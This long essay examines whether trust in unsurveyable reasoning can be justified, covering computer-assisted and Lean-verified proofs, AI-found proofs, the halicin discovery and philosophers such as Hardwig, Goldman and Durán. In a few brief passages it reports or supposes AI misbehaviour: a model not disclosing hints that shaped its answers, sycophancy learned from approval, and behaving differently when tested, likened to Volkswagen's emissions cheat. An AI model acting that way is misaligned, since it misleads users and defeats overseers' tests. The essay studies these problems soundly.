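A judge who cannot read the disputed step has to decide which adviser to believe. Mathematicians were in a similar position in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem that relied on a computer calculation too long for anyone to follow. The theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours.

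### The four-colour theorem

The proof is by contradiction, and starts from the smallest map that needs five colours, assuming such maps exist. If this map has a country with only three neighbours, shrinking that country to nothing leaves a smaller map, which needs only four colours. The three neighbours use at most three of these, so the fourth is free for the missing country, and the original map didn't need five colours. The smallest five-colour map therefore can't contain a country with three neighbours. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries "reducible" if a smallest five-colour map cannot contain it.

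Appel and Haken listed more than 1,400 larger arrangements and showed that a smallest five-colour map would have to contain at least one of them. Then they had a computer show that every arrangement on the list was reducible. A ring of 14 countries around an arrangement has 199,291 possible colourings, not counting those that only swap the colours around, and the calculations took about 1,200 hours.

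In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what a proof is. Mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, that is, read it through and see that each step followed. Nobody could survey this one, so he thought that believing it meant relying on a computer experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians whose colleague Simon, a genius, proves many results and then starts announcing others without proofs that anyone can follow. Eventually the Martians accept "Simon says" as a justification.

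Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people check whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that ordinary proofs also contain calculations, which readers accept partly because they trust whoever did them. Proofs without computers can be unsurveyable too. In Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says he believes nobody has ever known every detail of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians accept it because senior experts vouch for it. A surveyable proof can also be wrong. Alfred Kempe's short proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 1879, was accepted for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a flaw in it.

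The comparison with Simon is unfair to Appel and Haken, because other people could inspect their method and write their own programs. In the 1990s four mathematicians did so and reduced the list to 633 arrangements. Simon is more like an AI system that gives only its answer. But an AI system can also write out a proof, which others can check instead of taking its word.

In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal verification of the four-colour theorem, in which a computer checked the human part of the argument as well as the calculations. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*, a personal blog post, uses the 29 years between the original proof and its formal verification to illustrate how far formal checking used to lag behind new mathematics.

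### Referees who were 99% sure

The Kepler conjecture is that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%, of the space. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that combined a long written argument with large computer calculations. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, a panel of twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% sure it was correct.

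Hales decided that only a machine could settle whether the proof was correct. In January 2003 he announced a project to formalise it, and he finished in August 2014, so the formal check took nearly three times as long as the refereeing.

Mathematicians may want a computer to check even their own proofs. The German mathematician Peter Scholze was not entirely sure about one of his, Quanta Magazine (2021) reported, and in 2020 he publicly asked users of a program called Lean to verify it, which they did.

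### How a proof assistant works

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a precise language. This is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines are the statement that if *a* is twice some whole number *k*, and *b* is twice some whole number *m*, then *a* + *b* is twice some whole number *n*. The symbol ∃ means "there is". The last three lines are the proof, which uses *k* + *m* as *n* and calls a routine named "omega" to confirm that 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*). If the proof used *k* + *m* + 1 instead, Lean would reject it.

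Lean checks a proof in two stages. A large program, the elaborator, expands shortcuts such as "omega" into elementary steps. A small program, the kernel, then checks each of those steps against a few fixed rules. Mistakes in the elaborator don't cause Lean to accept a false theorem, because the kernel checks whatever the elaborator produces. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a company's accounts add up without knowing anything about its business.

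The kernel cannot check whether the statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone defines "even" using ∀, which means "for every", where the example has ∃. A number is now even only if it equals 2*k* for every *k*, which is impossible because no number can equal 0, 2, 4 and so on all at once. Lean would then accept a proof that every even number is greater than 100, because there are no even numbers to serve as counterexamples. Real mistakes are usually subtler. For whole numbers that cannot be negative, for instance, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may not mean the same thing in Lean.

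The kernel may also have bugs, and Lean's has had some. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. This protects well against programming errors, but less well against a mistake in the rules that all the versions share.

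A person can rely on a theorem checked in Lean without reading its proof, but they need to understand the statement and its definitions and have some reason to trust the checkers.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero and has important consequences for how the prime numbers are spread out. His proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would take about 24 years.

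Eight days earlier, Buzzard's blog had carried Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which explains what people should test before they believe that a Lean check makes an AI-generated proof correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies those tests to Alpöge's proof and declares full confidence in it, one day after its release. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.)

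| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | Mathlib already contained it, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | Two independent comparison tools found that it does |
| Could it exploit a fault in Lean? | Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it |

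Two of those checkers come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they can never accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026) also confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because a Lean file can declare any statement as an axiom, including the theorem it is supposed to prove. One of the independent checkers checked the whole proof in 28 minutes.

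A mathematician who wants to know whether the hypothesis is true can therefore read Mathlib's statement, which fits on one line, and the definitions behind it, but these don't explain why it is true. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the general approach and Claude supplied key steps. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them might make no sense. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, but he too thinks it is now clearly possible to prove something without understanding it.

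The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to this problem, also distinguishes between a proof being correct and people understanding it. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the institute describes the proof as "found and formally verified" but expects people to find it arduous to understand. It says the prize's principles concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

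This proof is the clearest counterexample to step 5 of the argument about AI, which says that people cannot evaluate reasoning they do not understand. Mathematicians evaluated it in a day, although nobody understood it. They did not evaluate how Claude found the proof, and didn't need to, because its validity doesn't depend on how it was found.

The proof is much weaker evidence for step 4, that some AI reasoning is beyond human understanding. Mathematicians had had the proof for only two weeks when the Clay Institute published its update. Alpöge says the code is full of garbage that he should have cleaned up, and he expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler one. Much of the length may be clutter, which would make the proof tedious to understand but not impossible.

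Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a rival proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. He had shared his work with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, and they were still working through it after the Lean checkers had accepted the 17 million lines. But if those readers reach the end, they will presumably know both that the hypothesis is true and why.

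### OpenAI's results

OpenAI's results are less settled. In September 2026 the company announced that an internal AI system had solved another of the Clay Institute's problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. The problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that it can, and comes with both a written proof and a Lean version. Around 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and formalising it took another 17, according to the company's account in Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*

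In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says that community members ran the Lean proof through checkers they had built themselves, and it passed. The article also reports a debate about whether the proof answers the original question. The Clay Institute's official description lists four statements, and proving any one of them would settle the problem. OpenAI says it has proved two of them, using a flow in which a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. Many mathematicians wanted to know what happens without that force, and passing the checkers doesn't show which question was the interesting one.

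Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper in November claiming that a flow can break down with no outside force. Later that month, Hindustan Times reported that nobody outside the team had confirmed that the paper's formal statement matched the Navier–Stokes problem, and that a numerical certificate the proof depends on had not been released. In its December update, the Clay Institute still referred to "claims" that the problem had been settled.

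Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that the Lean proof does not correspond to OpenAI's written proof. He also proves that no computer program could translate every ambiguous mathematical text faithfully into a formal language. That theorem is about all possible texts, so a careful person could still check one particular translation. If the Lean statement is right, a mismatch between the two proofs would not make OpenAI's theorem false. But people who read the written proof to learn why fluids can break down would be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked. People who read a model's chain of thought run a similar risk, because the reasoning they read may not be the reasoning that produced the answer.

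On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had a formal version at that point. According to the Xena post, around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, which nobody had yet tested systematically. Roughly 400 papers had none, including the three that were withdrawn. So on 12 November, someone still had to confirm that most of the formalised results matched the claims in the papers.

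Three of the 722 papers had been withdrawn, but this counts only the errors people had found by then, so the true error rate may be higher. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release had not endorsed the findings.

One of the October claims has since been proved independently of OpenAI's argument. The claim is that the function in the Riemann hypothesis never equals zero where the real part of its input is greater than 7/8. Under the hypothesis, all the zeros in question have a real part of exactly 1/2, so this weaker claim follows at once from Alpöge's theorem. OpenAI's manuscript could still contain a mistake, because Alpöge's theorem confirms only its conclusion.

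### Code that reviewers approve

Most software has no formal statement of what it is supposed to do. Leonardo de Moura recalls that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as building it, so it was worth doing only in critical areas such as cryptography. Programmers mostly rely on tests and on colleagues who read the code. Tests can cover only a sample of cases. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take 585 years.

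In July 2026 He and others (not the team that tested people on hypercubes) reported on 802 developers whose output doubled while their merge and revert rates stayed flat. The merge rate is the share of proposed changes that a team accepts, and the revert rate is the share of accepted changes that it later undoes. To take invented numbers, a group that used to propose 100 changes a month, of which colleagues accepted 80 and later undid 4, would now propose 200, of which colleagues accept 160 and undo 8. If the reviewers have no more hours, each change gets half as much of their time.

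Flat rates could mean that the new code is as good as the old and reviewers can judge it faster than they used to, or that reviewers have started to skim and the faults haven't surfaced yet. A team reverts only the changes it knows to be bad, and it often repairs a fault with a further change, which doesn't count as a revert. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by planting known faults in a sample of changes and comparing how many of them reviewers catch at the old and new volumes.

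Until someone does that, the study is reasonable evidence that teams can absorb twice as much code without obvious trouble, but weak evidence that anyone has understood it. A proof checker examines every line of a proof regardless of its length, but a person with twice as much code to read has to make time for the extra reading.

### Predictions that an experiment can test

Medicine and materials science have nothing like Lean, and the computational biologist Matthew Carter expects this to become a serious problem. In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), an essay for Asimov Press, he worries that AI systems will express discoveries in concepts that do not map onto human ones, or in forms that suit other AI systems better than people. He is less concerned with seeing inside the models than with understanding their output. He thinks the main danger is that useful discoveries will be lost among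 more output than any human institution can sort through, and he writes that discoveries nobody can interpret cannot be put to use.

Carter's own example, the diabetes drug metformin, suggests otherwise. Millions of people take it, and doctors have used it for some 70 years, although scientists still do not fully understand how it works. Carter points out that metformin came from a long chain of human research, from herbal medicine to clinical trials, and that AI discoveries may not. But a trial compares patients who take a drug with patients who don't, and that comparison works the same way whether a person or an AI discovered the drug.

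In 2020 Jonathan Stokes and colleagues used a neural network to identify the antibiotic halicin. They trained the network on measurements of how well 2,335 molecules stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, then used it to score about 6,000 other compounds, most of which researchers had developed or studied as drugs for other purposes. The team tested 99 of the highest-scoring compounds in the laboratory, and 51 stopped the bacteria from growing, compared with 2 of 63 low-scoring ones. Halicin, which scientists had earlier investigated as a possible diabetes treatment, was one of the 51, and it also cleared infections in mice.

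Researchers could see that halicin stopped bacteria from growing in a dish without knowing why the network had given it a high score. Stokes and colleagues investigated how the drug works only afterwards, and found evidence that it disrupts the electrical and chemical gradient across the bacterial membrane. This helps explain how halicin works, but not how the network picked it out.

Testing halicin in a dish does not show whether it is safe for people, however. Knowing how a drug works helps researchers guess which patients it might harm and which bacteria might resist it. A laboratory can test 99 molecules quickly, but a claim about a drug's effects over twenty years may take twenty years to test. Carter's worry about volume is strongest for claims like this. If AI systems produce far more of them than people can test, people will have to choose among them, and an intelligible reason is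 one of the few things they could base that choice on. Carter proposes building separate AI systems to explain findings to human researchers, who can then decide which to pursue.

### How these cases came to be known

People remember the four-colour theorem and halicin partly because someone managed to check them. Claims that were ignored because nobody could check them are mostly forgotten. The two cases are still valid counterexamples to step 5, since a single counterexample is enough.

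The selection matters when estimating how often unexplained answers from AI systems are right. OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, so the manuscripts are a poor guide to how the model would do on a problem someone else picked. The halicin study is unusual because it also reported its failures. A laboratory deciding whether to test a similar network's best suggestions against *E. coli* knows that 48 of the 99 in that study did not work, and can plan for failures.

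## Whether trust can be justified without understanding

The researchers who found halicin could test the network's suggestions in a dish to see which ones worked. Most people who act on an AI system's answer can't test it first, so they have to trust it. According to step 5 of the argument, they have no grounds for this trust if they don't understand the reasoning. But people already trust many things they don't understand, such as prescriptions and weather forecasts, and philosophers have long asked what makes this reasonable.

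### Steps nobody has followed and steps nobody could follow

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, distinguishes two degrees of epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if they don't know every step that bears on whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible to know every such step. A tax calculation is opaque to a client who hasn't read it, but the client could learn the steps from the accountant. A large language model's computation is essentially opaque to everyone, because nobody lives long enough to do the arithmetic behind even one token of its text.

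Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, point out that people can fail to know the steps either because they have no access to them or because they have access but can't check them all. A child might be able to follow any one of the steps, but ordinary human limits on time and memory prevent anyone from following them all. Essential opacity is therefore a much weaker condition than cognitive closure.

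Essential opacity does not always prevent people from understanding a result. Suppose a computer adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 10 billion, one at a time. A person doing one addition a second would need 317 years to follow it. But the sum of the first *n* whole numbers is *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so anyone can work out that the answer is 50,000,000,005,000,000,000 and see why. Humphreys also says that some simulations would no longer be opaque if mathematicians found exact solutions to the equations. Until they do, people who use the simulations need some other reason to believe the results.

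### Depending on experts

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that people are constantly in this position with one another. He believes relativity is correct, but he can't read the papers that support it and suspects he lacks the talent to learn how. He thinks such a belief is still rational if the person has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for it. Otherwise, the more a society knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be. A person who insisted on working everything out alone would have cruder beliefs.

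Scientists depend on experts too. Hardwig's example is a 99-author physics paper about particles with a property called charm. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, after others had spent about as long on the equipment. The team then looked through more than two million pictures to find 47 events. William Bugg, one of the physicists on the paper, told Hardwig that many of his co-authors would not even know how the team had arrived at a given number in it. Hardwig suggests that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the team as a whole knows it.

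This is a good reply to the view that trust always requires understanding, but it doesn't fully cover AI. Hardwig says that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. Each part of the physics paper and of the Higgs discovery had someone who could defend it. If a network recommends a treatment and nobody knows why, the chain ends with the network, and patients would need a reason to trust the network itself.

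In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts who disagree: their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests, and their track records. People can look for the same evidence about AI systems, but some of it is weaker.

Goldman suggests that an expert who answers every objection quickly and smoothly may know the subject better, though he warns that a skilled debater can give the same impression. A chatbot answers quickly and smoothly whether it is right or wrong. Credentials are also weaker evidence of expertise for an AI than for a person. A medical exam tests a small part of what a doctor needs to know, and an AI that passes may lack the rest of that knowledge, because abilities that usually go together in people may not go together in an AI.

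Agreement between systems counts for little if they share their mistakes. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he does, so that asking more of them adds nothing. Suppose two systems each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on the right answer 81% of the time and on the wrong one 1% of the time, so when they agree they are right in

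0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 98.8%

of cases. If the second system is a copy of the first, they always agree and are still right only 90% of the time. Language models that have learned from much of the same text probably fall somewhere in between.

Hardwig allows laypeople to reject an expert's view if they think the expert is biased, lying, or covering up for colleagues. He adds that bias matters less among experts, because they can test one another's arguments and will detect it. People who can't follow an AI system's reasoning are in the layperson's position, and they may not know what goals it learned in training. A system trained on human approval, for instance, may have learned to tell users what they want to hear.

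Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, thinks that philosophers have no good account of trust in AI-based science. Many hold that scientists who depend on each other's work need to trust one another, and that such trust is more than reliance on an instrument, because a colleague can take responsibility for a result. An AI system can't take responsibility, and if it is essentially opaque, no scientist can fully vouch for what it did.

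Other people can take some of that responsibility. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that the parties with a stake in a computer system, including the public, cannot assume its results are correct, because errors may have serious moral and legal consequences. A hospital that is accountable for its diagnostic program has a strong reason to test it thoroughly. Accountability encourages people to look for errors, but they also need a way to find them.

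### When an honest explanation fails

Human experts can often explain their reasons when asked, and perhaps AI systems could learn to do the same. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that explanation will sometimes fail, even if both sides are honest, rational and eager to succeed.

In their model, an explainer knows *N*ᴿ concepts, and the listener already knows *N*ᴷ of them. To explain a new concept, the explainer has to find a concept the listener knows and build a path from it to the new one. Suppose an engineer wants to explain to a doctor a diagnostic program that combines the verdicts of many decision trees. The doctor would understand it quickly if the engineer began with the idea of second opinions. But the engineer may begin with the mathematics, and the consultation may end before they find the better starting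 point.

The explainer tries one concept after another without knowing which ones the listener shares. The expected number of attempts is

*N*ᴿ / (*N*ᴷ + 1)

If an explainer has 1,000 concepts and the listener shares 9 of them, the explainer needs about 100 attempts on average to find a shared one. If the listener shares 99, the average is about 10. With time for only 30 attempts, an explainer with 9 shared concepts will fail about 76% of the time.

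Giving up early can also be rational. Suppose the two have no idea how much they share and consider every amount equally likely. They should then give the first attempt a 1 in 2 chance of working. Each failure suggests that they share less than they thought, so the estimated chance falls to 1 in 3 for the second attempt, 1 in 4 for the third, and so on. If success is worth ten times the effort of an attempt, they should stop after nine failures, when the estimate has fallen to 1 in 11. A pair who share 9 concepts out of 1,000 will fail nine times in a row 92% of the time, and will sensibly give up although a link exists.

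The result follows from the assumptions, but several of them are doubtful for AI. The explainer in the model does not know which concepts the listener shares. A real explainer can ask, and a language model trained on human text should be good at guessing what a doctor knows. The formula also depends almost entirely on the proportion of the explainer's concepts that the listener shares. If an AI system knew a million concepts and the listener knew half of them, the system would need about two attempts on average. Truong and colleagues say that greater expertise makes a system harder to explain, but in their model this happens only if the listener knows a smaller proportion of the system's concepts.

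Other assumptions make explanation too easy. The listener accepts any path from a familiar concept to the new one, however long, so the model leaves out working memory and every other limit in step 1. An explanation can fail only because the explainer never finds a place to start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually did not mention the hints that had changed its answers, which casts doubt on the claim by Truong and colleagues that machines have no incentive to withhold information and can put tacit knowledge into words.

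Truong and colleagues conclude that trust may be permanently necessary, which is more than their model shows. An explainer and listener who run out of time today can carry on tomorrow, and an explanation that works for one doctor can go into a textbook for the rest. Even if an explanation is impossible, the listener can reject the answer. The model shows why people may be tempted to trust a system, but gives no reason to think that the system deserves it. Truong and colleagues do warn that language models can win trust with convincing but spurious explanations. They recommend that developers build verifiable records of reliability in particular fields, much as calculators have earned trust by consistently getting sums right.

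### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Formanek defend this kind of trust philosophically with a view they call computational reliabilism. It extends Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. A reliable machine that made a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, whereas one good cup from a bad machine is luck. Durán and Formanek argue that a scientist is justified in believing the result of a simulation if the simulation reliably gives trustworthy results, even though nobody can survey its steps.

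The scientist still needs reasons to think that it is reliable. Durán and Formanek name four sources of them:

- Verification and validation: checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and that its results match measurements.
- Robustness: whether differently built models give the same result.
- The history of successes and failures of the techniques that went into it.
- Expert knowledge of the theory and of what results to expect.

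Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy illustrate robustness. One represented individual people, and the other flows of people between regions. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although it reached more of the population in the second. This is decent evidence that the timing did not depend on how the researchers represented the population. But both simulations had the same starting conditions, so their agreement could not reveal an error in those conditions.

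Durán and Formanek admit that the sources of reliability need to be reliable too, and that they can't say where this chain ends. Human experts and laboratory instruments raise the same problem, so it is hardly specific to AI.

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) applies the theory to medicine and argues that doctors can have good reasons to trust a reliable program without more transparency. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) suggests complementarity as another sign of reliability. Complementarity usually means that a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. Researchers can measure this only on cases where they know the right answers.

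Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and contrasts it with the view that people need to see how an algorithm reached its output. He also denies that accuracy is enough to justify believing the output. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to tell criminals from other people using about 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not just memorised the photographs the first time. Durán still thinks that nobody was justified in believing its verdicts, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted science connects it with the shape of a face.

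His verdict seems right, but the missing theory can't be the whole reason, because nobody could say why the network had picked out halicin either. The more serious problem is that the photographs of the two groups may have differed in some irrelevant way, such as lighting or clothing, though Wu and Zhang tried to rule this out. Looking inside the network could help settle the question. Durán calls it circular to justify an output by pointing to the functions that produced it, but finding that the network relied on collars would be an excellent reason to stop trusting it. So insight into a system's steps can destroy trust even if people don't need that insight to trust the system.

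A good record also may not carry over to new conditions. About 39% of the people in Wu and Zhang's photographs were criminals. If a network correctly labelled 95% of the criminals and 95% of the others, about 92% of the people it flagged in that collection would be criminals. In a crowd of 10,000 people with 100 criminals, the same network would flag 95 criminals and 495 others, so only 16% of the people it flagged would be criminals.

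Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. IBM reported success in the United States, though critics said it had exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of the program's recommendations matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgement. This shows that approval in one country was a poor guide to approval in another, but it doesn't prove that Watson was wrong, since the doctors might have been.

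### How much 300 correct answers prove

Suppose a system answers 300 test questions without a mistake. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

or just under 5%. With a higher error rate, the chance would be lower still. Statisticians would therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without an error put the rate below about 3/*n*. To get below one in a million takes some three million trials, which is a lot to ask if one mistake could kill someone. A single mistake in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

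The tester can do this calculation without knowing anything about how the system works, but must know several things about the test.

The trials have to be independent. If the 300 questions are 30 questions, each in ten slightly different wordings, and the system gets all ten wordings right or all ten wrong, there are only 30 independent trials, and the limit is 9.5%.

The test must also be the only one run. If a company tests 20 versions of a system, each with an error rate of 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one will answer 300 questions without a mistake. A customer who hears only about that version will be too confident in it.

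For test results to justify trust, the new cases have to come from the same source as the test cases. Suppose a diagnostic system is always right about common diseases but wrong about one in five rare cases, and rare cases make up 2% of the test. Its overall error rate on the test is 0.4%, so it has a 30% chance of a perfect score on 300 cases. At a specialist hospital where half the cases are rare, it would be wrong 10% of the time.

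Finally, the system must not behave differently when somebody is testing it. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut emissions during it. The cars passed, and more tests of the same kind would have made the false record more convincing. An AI system that recognised tests and behaved differently during them would cause the same problem, whether its developers intended this or it developed the behaviour in training. Inspectors caught Volkswagen after researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI is to check a random sample of the system's completed work, so that it can't detect in advance which cases will be checked. This works only if someone can find out which answers were right.

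### What people can check, and when

How far people need to rely on a record depends on when, if ever, they can check the answer. The table gives one example of each possibility and what each position would advise. (None of these philosophers discusses the examples, so the table extends their views.)

| | Checkable at once | Checkable later | Not checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | The factors of a large number | Whether it will rain tomorrow | Who wrote an anonymous medieval poem |
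| **People should see how the system works** | Multiply the factors | Ask how the system made the forecast | Ask for the reasons, and reject the answer without them |
| **Computational reliabilism** | Multiply the factors | Rely on the forecast as far as the system's record and design support it | Rely on it a little, if the system does well on similar poems by known authors |
| **Hardwig** | Get someone competent to multiply them | Defer to meteorologists who have assessed the system | Defer to literary scholars, and suspend judgement if they are divided |
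| **Truong and colleagues** | Multiply the factors | Seek an explanation, then fall back on the record | Seek an explanation, then choose between trust and rejection |

If people can check the system's answer immediately, the positions hardly differ, and people need to trust only the check, not the system. Mathematicians do this when they accept a proof because a proof assistant has verified it.

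When the check comes later, the positions differ. The reliabilist has the better case for weather forecasts, because a forecaster who predicts rain or no rain every day makes 300 forecasts in under a year, and anyone can compare them with the weather. Wet days tend to come together, so the results are not fully independent and are somewhat weaker evidence than 300 separate trials would be. A change in the climate could also make old results a worse guide. But a person who has kept count and found the forecasts accurate has good grounds for taking an umbrella when rain is forecast, even without knowing any meteorology, so step 5 is false in this case.

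The case is weaker if the results arrive slowly or only in part. A bank can count how many borrowers approved by its AI system repaid their loans, but it never learns whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. The system might wrongly reject thousands of good borrowers and still have an excellent record. To find out, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of rejected applicants and accept the losses.

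Step 5 is most plausible for questions nobody can ever check. Scholars could test a system on 300 medieval poems whose authors they know, but those poems are not a random sample of all medieval poems. The author of an anonymous one may have left no signed work, in which case the right name is not on the system's list. So a perfect score on the signed poems would be weak evidence that the system is right about the anonymous ones.

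Reasons help most when an answer can't be checked, as when an AI system names the author of an anonymous poem. If the system pointed to a dialect word or an unusual habit of rhyme, scholars could look for it in that poet's known work and judge how strongly it supported the attribution. They might still disagree, and they would never find out who was right. But a name without reasons would give them almost nothing to assess, whether it came from an AI system or a professor.
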